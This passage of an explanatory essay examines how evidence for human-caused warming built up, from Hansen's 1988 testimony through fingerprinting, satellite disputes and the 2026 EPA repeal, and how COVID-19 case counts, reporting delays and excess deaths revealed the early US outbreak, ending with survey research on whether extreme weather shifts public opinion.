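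Even Hansen's supporters blurred the distinction and credited him with a much stronger claim than the one he had made. In *Global Warming*, his May 1989 testimony to a House subcommittee, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider defended Hansen but described the 99% as the chance that the buildup of greenhouse gases had caused the unusual warmth. RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), by Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as the institute's director, also says that Hansen was 99% sure people were already seeing the effects of human-caused warming.

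The drought caused more confusion. Hansen told the senators that they could not blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. He claimed instead that the odds of a hot summer would rise, so that by the 1990s, 55–70% of Washington's summers would be as hot as the hottest third in 1950–1980. The Associated Press got this right in the opening sentence of its report of the hearing, which it has since republished (Associated Press, 2018). But in *1988* (Hansen, 2021), a draft chapter of his memoirs, Hansen recalls that most stories and television newscasts said he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect.

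### Three standard deviations

Hansen's 99% came from comparing the size of the warming with the size of the noise. Scientists usually measure such noise by its standard deviation, the typical distance of a single year from the average. In his memoir Hansen gives this as 0.13 °C for global temperature, so the warming came to about three standard deviations:

0.4 °C ÷ 0.13 °C ≈ 3.1

If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a year that warm about once in a thousand years. Hansen more cautiously put the chance at 1%.

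The weak point in this calculation is the 0.13. Thirty years of data show how much the temperature varies from year to year, but they can't reveal a natural swing that takes a century. If the oceans could warm the planet by a few tenths of a degree over several decades on their own, 0.4 °C would not be unusual, and a sceptic could accept every thermometer reading but still reject the 99%.

The same arithmetic shows why detection takes so long. Simple models at the time projected almost 0.2 °C of warming per decade. At that rate, warming takes about 20 years to reach three standard deviations (0.39 °C). At 0.1 °C per decade, it takes 39 years. Researchers can shorten the wait somewhat by fitting a line through all the years instead of comparing the latest one with the average, but warm years tend to cluster, which reduces the gain. Better thermometers would not help much, because most of the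 noise comes from the climate itself.

The Northern Hemisphere had cooled between 1940 and 1970 while carbon dioxide was rising, which was an obvious problem for the theory. In 1981 Hansen's group expected the warming to emerge from natural variability by the end of the century. Hansen announced in 1988 that it already had.

### Why colleagues thought he was early

On the morning of the hearing, Hansen sat in a meeting at NASA headquarters, finishing his statement. He recalls that the meeting's chairman, Ichtiaque Rasool, said "no respectable scientist" would claim that anyone had detected human-made warming yet. Hansen told the room that he knew one who was about to do so.

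Schneider was friendlier, but he told the House that it would take another decade or possibly two to be sure, because the warming of the 1980s had to continue first. Physics Today's *Climate Modelers Struggle to Understand Global Warming* reported in February 1990 that the prevailing view was that the world had warmed by about 0.5 °C over the past century, "a weak signal" not much larger than the fluctuations between years.

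Some of the objections concerned the thermometers. Cities, which are warmer than the countryside, had grown up around many of them. Thomas Karl, a US government scientist with access to a large network of rural stations, and the British climatologist Phil Jones checked the American part of the record and found that Hansen's institute had overstated the warming in the United States by about 0.3 °C. The climatologist Patrick Michaels then wrote in the *Washington Post* that there might have been no global warming to speak of. Schneider replied that even if the whole world's record had as large an error as the American one, Hansen's figure for the past century would fall only from 0.8 °C to about 0.5 °C, so city heat could explain only part of the warming.

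Critics also cited a study that found no overall warming in the contiguous United States since 1895. The study made headlines, but Physics Today pointed out that the country covers only 1–2% of the globe.

The objection to his attribution was better. The models of the time left out much else that affects the climate, including volcanoes, changes in the sun and industrial sulphur pollution, which may have a cooling effect. The size of these influences was unknown, so the models could have predicted about the right amount of warming by coincidence. The George C. Marshall Institute circulated a report among policymakers suggesting that a 0.3–0.5% change in solar output, together with other natural factors, might account for the warming. This wasn't a strong rival explanation, because satellites had measured a variation of no more than 0.1% over the last sunspot cycle, but nobody had ruled it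 out.

Schneider still thought legislators had good grounds to act before anyone had detected the warming. He thought the strongest reason for concern was the well-tested physics of heat-trapping gases, and that the small trend in thermometer readings added little to it. In his view, waiting for more evidence was also a value judgement.

Some senators were more certain than the scientists. According to Hansen, the committee's chairman, J. Bennett Johnston, said in his opening remarks that the greenhouse effect had "ripened beyond theory" and was now a fact. In May 1989, by contrast, the White House budget office told Hansen to add a sentence to his upcoming testimony saying that the relative contribution of natural processes and human activities to "these forcings" was scientifically unknown. (A forcing is anything that pushes the climate towards warming or cooling, such as a rise in greenhouse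 gases.) The office later made an exception for CFCs, because it couldn't deny that people had made them.

That sentence went well beyond Hansen's scientific critics, who doubted that he had shown what was causing the warming. The budget office cast doubt on what was causing the rise in the gases themselves, though Schneider told the House that same month that humans were virtually certain to be responsible for the rise in carbon dioxide.

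### Fingerprints

Solving the attribution problem required more information than a single global average. Klaus Hasselmann, a German climate scientist, set out a method for this in 1979 and developed it further in the 1990s. Researchers call it fingerprinting because each possible cause of warming should leave its own pattern across regions, seasons and heights in the atmosphere.

Hasselmann's method starts with a climate model, which gives the pattern of change to expect from one cause. Long simulations with no outside influence on the climate then show how much each part of the pattern varies naturally. His main idea was to give more weight to the parts where the expected change is large compared with the natural variation, even if the change is larger elsewhere.

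Suppose a model predicts that the tropical ocean will warm by 0.2 °C and the Arctic by 0.6 °C. Natural swings in the two regions are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 °C in the tropics and 0.6 °C in the Arctic. If an analyst weights each region by its predicted warming, the result depends mostly on the Arctic, and the combined signal is about 1.1 times the noise. Hasselmann's method instead weights each region by its predicted warming divided by the square of the local standard deviation. This gives most of the weight to the tropics and raises the signal-to-noise ratio to about 2.2 with the same data.

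To attribute the warming, researchers fit several patterns to the observations at once:

observed change = a × (greenhouse pattern) + b × (solar pattern) + c × (volcanic pattern) + noise

If the plausible range for *a* excludes zero, researchers have detected the influence of greenhouse gases. If the range also includes 1, the model's estimate of the size of the effect is about right. The method depends on models for the patterns and usually for the noise, so a sceptic who distrusts the models has some reason to distrust the result.

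The stratosphere provides the clearest example. A brighter sun would warm both the ground and the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs sunlight. Extra carbon dioxide warms the ground but cools the stratosphere, where it mainly helps the thin air radiate heat to space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this in 1967, long before the data were good enough to check it. Manabe, who also testified at the 1988 hearing, shared half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hasselmann.

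The prediction of stratospheric cooling was risky in Popper's sense, but modellers were confident about it. Jerry Mahlman, who directed the government laboratory where Manabe worked, put the probability of large stratospheric cooling at more than 90%, according to Physics Today.

The stratosphere did cool, but partly because it had lost ozone, which absorbs sunlight. In the lower stratosphere, the cooling was therefore stronger evidence against the sun as the cause of global warming than for carbon dioxide. Higher up, carbon dioxide accounts for more of the cooling.

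By the mid-1990s Hasselmann's group was reporting, with about 95% confidence, that natural variability could not explain the recent pattern of warming at the surface. The assessments of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, changed over the same period:

| Report | What the IPCC concluded about human influence | Probability the wording stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could also be natural; unequivocal detection is unlikely for a decade or more | None given |
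| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | Over 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to have been the dominant cause since the mid-20th century | Over 95% |
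| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

In 1990 the IPCC's position was much closer to Schneider's than to Hansen's. In 1995 it reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and in 2001 it said that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming. By 2021 it wrote that humans had "unequivocally" caused warming. Controlled experiments on the climate were still impossible, but the planet had warmed further and more kinds of evidence pointed to the same cause.

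RealClimate checks Hansen's 1988 claim by comparing observed temperatures with later simulations that include only natural influences. Temperatures had left the natural range by about 1978. Even if the estimated noise is doubled, every year after 1985 lies more than three standard deviations above the level expected from natural influences alone. Schmidt concludes that Hansen was right, though he admits that Hansen was taking a risk. Schmidt is hardly a neutral judge of his predecessor, and the simulations come from the same institute, but the IPCC's later findings support the same conclusion. The critics could still be right that the evidence available in 1988 did not yet justify Hansen's confidence about the cause.

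### The satellites that disagreed

During the 1990s, the best evidence against the warming shown by surface thermometers came from satellites. Oxygen in the air gives off microwaves whose strength depends on its temperature, and US weather satellites had measured them since late 1978. John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, turned these measurements into a temperature record for the lowest several kilometres of the atmosphere. It covered almost the whole globe, and city heat barely affected it. From 1979 to 1995 it showed a slight cooling of about 0.05 °C per decade.

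In climate models, the lower atmosphere warms at least as fast as the surface. Satellites showed it warming more slowly, so there had to be a mistake in the thermometer readings, the satellite data or the models. A sceptic had good reason to suspect the thermometers, which had known problems.

Most of the trouble was with the satellites. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that drag from the upper atmosphere was gradually lowering their orbits. This changed the angle at which they viewed the atmosphere, which appeared in the analysis as false cooling. Correcting for the orbital decay alone changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade.

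The satellites also drifted in the time of day at which they passed over a given place, so some of them took their later readings at a different hour from their earlier ones. Christy and Spencer had corrected for this, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that they had applied the correction in the wrong direction. Christy and Spencer accepted the error, and their trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade. Mears and Wentz's own analysis showed about 0.19. In 2006 a US government review co-written by Christy concluded that the disagreement over the global average no longer existed, although a discrepancy in the tropics remained.

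As with the faulty South Pole ozone readings, a second instrument had seemed to contradict a real change because of an error in how people used it. This error took over a decade to correct, compared with months for the ozone error. Until then, anyone arguing in public that the planet wasn't warming could cite a respectable dataset.

### How the old projections turned out

Hansen had also put forecasts on the record in 1988, which made it possible to check him later. His model projected warming under three scenarios for greenhouse gases. RealClimate compares them with what happened from 1984, about when his group ran the simulations, to 2017:

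| Scenario | Assumption about greenhouse gases | Warming per decade | Forcing compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Business as usual | 0.33 °C | Almost twice as high |
| B | Intermediate growth | 0.28 °C | 20–30% too high |
| C | No net growth after 2000 | 0.16 °C | About 40% too low |
| Observed | | 0.19–0.21 °C | |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by a third or more, mainly because it assumed too much forcing. People decide how much gas to emit, and a climate model calculates only the warming that follows. With the forcing corrected, scenario B gives 0.20–0.22 °C per decade, very close to the observations. The model was still probably somewhat too sensitive to carbon dioxide. It gave 4.2 °C of warming for a doubling of the gas, and Schmidt infers that about 3.6 °C would have fitted better.

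Most of the excess in scenario B came from CFCs, which also trap heat. Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments restricted these gases under the Montreal Protocol in response to warnings about the ozone layer. The restrictions made the group's warning about warming look exaggerated.

In 1998 Michaels told Congress that Hansen's 1988 predictions had been wrong by 300%. RealClimate says that he used a graph from which he had erased scenarios B and C. That is hard to defend, but Hansen's Senate statement had described scenario A as "business as usual", and a senator could easily have taken it for the forecast.

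*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2019) ran a broader test. It compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming observed afterwards. Ten matched. When the comparison used warming per unit of forcing, to separate errors in the physics from bad guesses about emissions, 14 matched. Schmidt co-wrote this paper too, but all the projections were published before the temperatures were measured, so nobody could have fitted them to the result.

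The correction is fair when testing climate physics, but less fair when testing the warnings that legislators heard, which combined the physics with a guess about emissions. Some of those warnings look overstated so far. Schneider told the House in 1989 that a warming of several degrees within 50 years was a better-than-even bet. In the 37 years since, the planet has warmed by roughly 1 °C.

### An accepted fact and a repealed rule

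The signal is no longer weak. In NASA's record, 2024 was the warmest year so far, at about 1.28 °C above the 1951–1980 average, or nearly ten of Hansen's standard deviations. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55 °C above the late 19th-century average and 2025 at about 1.44 °C, the second or third warmest year depending on the dataset.

In the United States, the "endangerment finding" was the main legal link between this evidence and policy. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide, based on the science, whether they endanger people. In 2009 the agency found that six of them do. The Independent's *What to know about EPA decision to revoke a scientific finding* describes the finding as the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles, power plants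 and other sources, and notes that federal courts repeatedly rejected challenges to it.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its August 2025 proposal had relied partly on a report by five authors who questioned how severe the effects of climate change are. *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026) found that the agency's announcement of the final rule relied far more on legal arguments than on rejecting climate science. President Trump, however, called the whole thing "a giant scam".

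National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives the two main grounds for the repeal. The EPA now says the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also says such standards would be futile, because ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate through 2100.

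Neither argument requires denying that the planet is warming or that people are causing it, so the repeal could stand even if Hansen's claims about detection and attribution are entirely correct. The EPA may have chosen these arguments because the science had already survived challenges in court. If judges agree that the law gives the agency no such power, further warming won't restore it, and a future administration would probably need Congress to change the law.

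Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* lists a lawsuit against the repeal by 17 health and environmental groups, filed within a week of the announcement, and another filed in March by a coalition that includes 24 states. Young plaintiffs also asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the repeal while their own challenge continues. The court refused on 5 October 2026, according to Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026).

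## COVID-19 case counts: a signal that doubled every few days

In early 2020, the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States rose about seventyfold in 15 days. That growth was clearly distinguishable from noise without statistics, whereas global warming took decades to show up in temperature records. But each infection entered the count many days after it happened, and the virus kept spreading in the meantime.

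Officials in Wuhan, China, announced on 31 December 2019 that they were investigating an outbreak of pneumonia. By late February the coronavirus responsible was spreading in several other countries, and American health officials had begun to warn that it would spread in the United States too. Two of their best-known warnings came on 25 February and 11 March.

### The warning at 14 cases

On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who directed the respiratory disease centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that she expected the virus to spread in American communities. "It's not so much a question of if this will happen anymore," she said, according to the CDC (2020) transcript. The open questions were when, and how many people would become severely ill. Doctors had no vaccine and no approved drug, so she talked about closing schools, working from home and cancelling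 large gatherings. She had told her children over breakfast that the family needed to prepare for major disruption.

Messonnier was much less sure about severity. She said nobody knew whether the virus, if it spread widely, would prove "reasonably mild" or very severe. Her confidence about the spread came mainly from countries such as Italy, Iran and South Korea, where people were catching the virus from unknown sources. Unlike Molina and Rowland, who had warned about the ozone layer on the basis of chemistry alone, she was extrapolating from spread that other countries had already measured.

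The United States then had 14 confirmed cases, in 12 returning travellers and two of their close contacts. Another 43 people had tested positive after the government flew them home, 40 of them from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. Messonnier said there was no spread in the community.

There was very little evidence for that last claim. The CDC's testing guidance focused on travellers and contacts of known patients, so doctors would have found few other cases whether or not the virus was spreading. The absence of such cases therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. An ABC News reporter asked why the agency wasn't testing more widely if it was so sure that spread was coming. Messonnier answered that it was setting up additional surveillance for that purpose. The first known American case with no link to travel or to a known patient became public the next day.

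President Trump had said that same morning that the virus was a problem that would go away. When a reporter asked about this, Messonnier said the virus might decline in the summer, as influenza does, but the CDC was preparing as if it would not. At about the same time, Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said the country had contained the virus "pretty close to airtight".

### The warning at a thousand cases

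Anthony Fauci, the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, testified to a House committee on 11 March. When the chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, asked him whether the worst was yet to come, he said, "Yes, it is."

The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response* (2020), also records the CDC director, Robert Redfield, giving the latest count. Set beside Messonnier's, it shows how much had changed in 15 days:

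| | 25 February 2020 | 11 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed US cases | 14, plus 43 among people flown home | More than 990 |
| US deaths | None reported | 31 |
| Public health laboratories with a working test | The CDC and 12 state or local departments | More than 75 |

Going from 14 cases to 990 takes a little over six doublings, or one every two and a half days. Some of that growth came from testing more people, so the virus was probably spreading more slowly than the case count suggested. Totals also varied by source. Maloney cited 647 cases that morning, while The Hill's *Top health official Fauci says coronavirus outbreak ‘going to get worse’* (2020) used a Johns Hopkins University count of more than 1,000.

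A Republican member, Glenn Grothman, pressed Fauci to say how many people would catch the virus and how many would die. Fauci refused to give a number because it depended on the response. If the country was complacent, he said, infections could reach "many, many millions". As with Hansen's temperature scenarios, part of the forecast was a guess about what people would do.

He was more definite about severity. About 3% of people with confirmed infections had died, but he thought that many mild cases had gone uncounted and that the true figure was around 1%. That would make the virus ten times as deadly as seasonal flu, whose death rate he put at 0.1%.

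He also told the committee that if the country waited until it had many more cases, it would be "multiple weeks behind". He wanted people to change their behaviour even in places with no cases.

Reactions to Fauci's warning did not divide neatly by party. Axios (2020) observed that his message matched other health officials' but contradicted Trump's. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, said the risk to Americans "remains low". Another Republican, Jody Hice, thought everyone on the committee would agree with Fauci that the worst was yet to come. According to one Democratic member, the whole committee had already voted for $8.3 billion in emergency funding. Members argued mostly about whether the administration had handled the outbreak well.

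Grothman suggested that much of the public wasn't alarmed because people remembered SARS, a related virus that had caused great fear in the early 2000s, and the horrible things they had expected hadn't happened. Fauci said SARS had infected about 8,000 people and killed about 775. Anyone who had concluded from SARS that such warnings tend to be exaggerated would have been sceptical at first of warnings about COVID-19.

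Roll Call's *Coronavirus spread will likely get worse, ‘serious mitigation’ is necessary* (2020) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on the day of the hearing.

### What a case count measures

A case count is the number of infections that led to a positive test and a report. To be counted in February 2020, an infected American first had to develop symptoms, which could take up to two weeks and for many people never happened. They then had to see a doctor, who had to call the health department and get its approval for a test. Most departments then had to send the sample to the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta.

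Suppose that new infections double every three days and that it takes 12 days for an infection to appear in the count. The cases reported today are then infections from 12 days ago. Since then, new infections have doubled four times:

2^(12 ÷ 3) = 2⁴ = 16

If infections double every three days and each takes 12 days to appear in the case counts, 100 new cases reported today mean that 1,600 people are catching the virus today, assuming every infection eventually gets a test. If only one infection in six gets a test, the 100 reported cases represent 600 infections 12 days ago, and 9,600 people are catching the virus today.

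The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | New infections today for each one the count reflects, with a 12-day delay |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 64 |
| 3 days | 16 |
| 4 days | 8 |
| 6 days | 4 |

If the delay and the share of infections tested both stay constant, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, only later. An official in early March 2020 could therefore learn more from how fast the count was rising than from how high it was. But the share tested was changing quickly, which made even the growth rate hard to interpret.

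The delay also hides the effect of any action. If a government stopped all transmission overnight, the daily count in this example would keep rising for another 12 days and reach 16 times its starting level, so the policy would seem to have failed. Conversely, *COVID-19 Projections*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, warned in 2020 that cases would keep falling for a while after restrictions eased, and called this a "false signal" that the pandemic was under control.

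Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but they come later still. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* uses an average delay of 23 days between infection and death. At Fauci's 1% fatality rate, the 31 deaths reported by 11 March imply roughly 3,100 infections by about 17 February, eight days before Messonnier gave the count as 14. The real number was probably lower, because most of the dead were over 70 and the virus is much more dangerous at that age. But even 310 infections, a tenth of the estimate, would have been more than 20 times the official count.

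### How many infections the counts missed

Most people who recover from the virus carry antibodies against it for months, so a blood test can show a past infection that nobody diagnosed. Starting in the spring of 2020, researchers used these tests to estimate how many infections the official counts had missed.

Kalish, Klumpp-Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Undiagnosed SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity during the first 6 months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested for antibodies in about 8,000 American adults who had never been diagnosed with COVID-19. They estimated that 4.6% of such adults had been infected, which comes to about 16.8 million undiagnosed infections by mid-July 2020, in addition to 3.5 million diagnosed cases. That is 4.8 undiagnosed infections for every diagnosed one, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 6.8. The participants were volunteers, and 83% had a college degree, compared with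 28% of the population. The researchers adjusted for this, but volunteers may differ from other people in ways that no adjustment captures.

The ratio of infections to reported cases varied enormously from place to place. *Comparison of seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infections with cumulative and imputed COVID-19 cases* (Byambasuren, Dobler and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 17 surveys from the first months of the pandemic. The estimated ratio ranged from 0.56 to 717 and was above ten in about half of the surveys. It was about 8 in Geneva, 12 in Stockholm and 46 in Los Angeles County. The highest ratio was in Guilan, a province of Iran where a third of the population seemed to have had the virus by April 2020 but officials had recorded very few cases.

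The most extreme ratios may be wrong. A ratio below 1 would mean that fewer people had caught the virus than had tested positive for it, so the two surveys that found one, in southern Brazil and the Faroe Islands, must reflect chance or imperfect tests. Test errors can also make the ratio too high. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people surveyed have had the virus, and that the antibody test wrongly gives a positive result for 2% of the others. The test will produce 198 false positives and at most 100 true ones. A survey that didn't correct for this would report roughly three times the true number of infections.

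Case counts were least complete in the first weeks, when officials most needed them, and became more complete as testing expanded. By March 2021, according to *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections*, tests had confirmed about one in 2.3 American infections since the start of the pandemic.

### More tests, more cases

On 11 March, Jordan told the committee that more test kits would inevitably show more positive cases, which he took as a reason not to read too much into a rising count. Maloney said that without tests nobody could know how many people had the virus, and she took this as a reason to distrust a low count. Both were right that the count depended on testing.

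Maloney had the stronger argument at that point. The United States and South Korea had confirmed their first cases a day apart, but South Korea had since tested more than 196,000 people and the CDC about 4,900. The CDC had developed a test quickly, but one component of the kits it sent to state laboratories didn't work, and fixing this took several weeks. Faulty readings had also confused the disputes over ozone and temperature, but researchers in those disputes had plenty of readings to work with.

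People can check whether increased testing alone explains a rise in case counts. If a country tests twice as many people while the virus spreads no further, it will find more cases, but a smaller share of tests should come back positive, and hospital admissions and deaths should not increase.

Death counts were also disputed. Many of those who died were old or already had heart or lung disease, and sceptics argued that they had died *with* the virus and not *from* it. COVID-19 deaths could also be missed. Redfield told the committee that some deaths that had looked like influenza had turned out to be COVID-19.

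*Excess mortality* is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number normally expected for that place and time of year, so it doesn't depend on the cause written on each death certificate. Suppose a city usually has 100 deaths a week. During an outbreak it has 150, and doctors attribute 30 of them to the virus. If those 30 people would have died that week anyway, the total would still be about 100. Since there were 50 extra deaths, the count of 30 looks more like an undercount than an exaggeration.

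In May 2022 the WHO estimated that the world had about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years. That gap is very hard to reconcile with the idea that officials had inflated the toll by relabelling ordinary deaths, at least for the world as a whole.

Excess mortality shows more reliably that deaths rose than why they rose. The total includes people who died because hospitals were full or because they put off treatment, and it is lowered by the deaths that lockdowns prevented, for example from flu. The expected number of deaths is itself an estimate, and many countries don't register all deaths, so the WHO had to fill the gaps with statistical models. A sceptic could still dispute how many of the 14.9 million excess deaths the virus caused directly.

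### What acting a week earlier might have done

Widespread control measures began in the United States around 15 March, 19 days after Messonnier's briefing. If infections were doubling every three days, they grew about eightyfold in that time.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated what a faster response would have achieved. They modelled how the virus spread within and between American counties, using data on people's movements. They fitted the model to reported cases and deaths to estimate how quickly the virus was spreading in each place as the controls took effect. They then reran the model with the same sequence of changes in the rate of spread starting on 8 March.

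Starting one week earlier would have prevented 32,335 deaths nationwide by 3 May, or 49% of those reported, according to the Columbia summary. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 59,351, or 91%. In the New York area, starting one week earlier would have prevented 78% of deaths.

The New York figure is close to what simple doubling would produce. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so starting a week sooner should prevent about 80% of them. The virus was probably spreading more slowly in much of the rest of the country, which would explain the lower national figure. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a similar model for England and found that acting a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74% by the start of June.

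These numbers depend on the assumption that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when the official count was far lower. That is doubtful, because the count helped persuade them to comply. The Columbia researchers acknowledge that compliance might have lagged, and that uncertainty, economic worries and logistics slow real decisions.

The model also treats all the measures as a single package. According to Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of an early version of the study, this limited the usefulness of the study's conclusions, which applied mainly to dense cities. Because the comparison stops on 3 May, when most Americans had not yet had the virus, some of the people counted as saved might have died in a later wave. Delay still helped, since patients who fell ill later could benefit from better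 treatment or a vaccine.

Evidence from actual policies is less dramatic. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order had only a modest effect on how soon cases and deaths peaked, although they took considerably longer to peak in regions that acted late. This doesn't refute the model, because the time to the peak is a different outcome from the number of deaths, but it is a reason not to treat 32,335 as a measurement.

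### What the counts settled

The counts vindicated Messonnier on spread within about two weeks. A rise from 14 cases to almost a thousand would have been extraordinary if containment had been close to airtight, and more testing could not explain the deaths. By mid-March, governments across the country were acting on her warning, although Democrats and Republicans later behaved quite differently during the pandemic.

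Severity took longer to measure because it required knowing the number of infections as well as deaths. Fauci's estimate of 1% was fairly accurate. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections* uses a death rate of 0.68% of all infections, which is still about seven times the figure he gave for flu. It also estimates that about 65 million Americans had caught the virus by March 2021. Fauci had warned that complacency could lead to "many, many millions" of infections, and the country had that many despite months of restrictions.

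The case counts gave no reason to favour either an animal origin or a laboratory escape, because a virus from either source could double at the same rate.

The counts were also of little help in judging which measures did more good than harm. Places usually introduced several measures within days of each other, which made it hard to separate the effect of closing schools from that of cancelling concerts. Messonnier had said at her briefing that the measures most likely to slow the virus, such as school closures, were also the most likely to have unwanted consequences, including missed work and lost income. People who accepted every figure for infections and deaths could still disagree about whether a particular school should have closed.

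## Whether signals change public opinion and law

Americans began closing schools and businesses within three weeks of the CDC's warning about COVID-19. Some members of Congress were still disputing the cause of the ozone hole ten years after scientists reported it. Three famous stories are too few to show that fast, frightening signals change minds and slow ones don't. Survey researchers have studied whether people change their beliefs after experiencing a signal themselves, and political scientists have compared the laws that followed different disasters.

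### Does extreme weather change minds about the climate?

People who say they have lived through extreme weather tend to worry more about climate change. *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a survey analysis of more than 128,000 people in 142 countries. Those who reported a climate-related hazard in the past five years were more likely than others in the same country to call climate change a very serious threat. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found a similar link in 27 of the 32 that relied on people's own reports of the weather.

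People's beliefs about the climate could also affect how they remember the weather. Several papers in the review found that people who already worry about the climate are more likely to remember a hot week as a heatwave. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers can avoid the problem by matching survey answers to measured temperatures, but the effect then usually shrinks. Some studies find that people are slightly more likely to believe in global warming when interviewed in an unusually warm week, but this fades as the weather cools. People in hot places may also differ from people elsewhere in ways unrelated to heat.

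Panel studies deal with that by interviewing the same people repeatedly. The few that Howe and colleagues found showed little or no effect. Gärtner and Schoen (2021) later tracked as many as 18,010 German voters from 2016 to 2019. Using data from 514 weather stations, they found that unusual local weather did not make people more aware of climate change as a political problem.

One reason for the mixed results is that studies measure extreme weather in different ways. In *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, Quoß and Rudolph (2026) counted at least 280 plausible measures in the literature. They ran the same analysis with 34 of these measures on a panel of almost 3,000 Swiss residents, interviewed in early 2018 and late 2019. Two measures showed that extreme weather increased support for stricter climate policy, one showed that it reduced support, and 31 showed no significant effect. At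 the usual 5% threshold, 34 tests would produce one or two significant results on average by chance alone. Published studies almost always report that extreme weather raises concern, so Quoß and Rudolph suspect that researchers submit, and journals accept, too few null results.

The panel included two record-breaking summers, but people with more extreme weather at home did not even perceive it as more extreme. That might be because everyone in Switzerland had heard about the heat. If the news changed minds equally in hot and mild districts, a comparison between districts would not show the change.

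American polls provide slight evidence of such a national effect. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share who worried "a great deal" about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* But three winters are a small sample, and in 2017 a new president had also just taken office.

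Arias and Blair (2024), in *Exposure to extreme weather events increases public support for climate migrants*, surveyed people in Florida, Louisiana and Texas around the time of Hurricane Ian in 2022. Those who had experienced the storm were more supportive of measures to limit climate change and adapt to it, but the effect had faded six months later.

Support for climate policy seems to depend more on whether people blame climate change for extreme weather than on how exposed they are to it. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*. For five of seven kinds of extreme weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policies than people elsewhere. The other two results pointed in opposite directions and disappeared after further checks. But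 people who thought climate change had worsened their country's weather were consistently more supportive. The survey couldn't show whether any particular respondent had been through a flood or a fire, and people who already favour climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for the weather.

### A gap that grew with the evidence

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The answers by party come from its 2026 poll and from an earlier analysis by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*:

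| Say the effects have begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The evidence for global warming grew much stronger over this period. That should have moved both parties towards accepting it, but Republicans moved away.

Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39% to 56%, while the share who thought its effects had begun fell, so missing the news alone cannot explain the decline. Dunlap attributes it to voters taking cues from politicians and commentators they trust. Conservative commentators began attacking the evidence in the 1990s, particularly around the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and Republican leaders became sceptical too.

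The timing fits, but the polls can't prove it, because Gallup interviews different people each year and some people change parties. If Republicans who worried about the climate became independents or Democrats, the gap would widen without anyone changing their mind. That probably explains some of the change, though many people would have to switch parties to produce a gap of 54 points.

The same division appears in views on policy. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action on climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) notes that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked this question.

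### People stayed home before governments told them to

During COVID-19, phone location data showed what people did, which was better evidence than survey answers. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tracked customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April, and much of the drop came before most stay-at-home orders.

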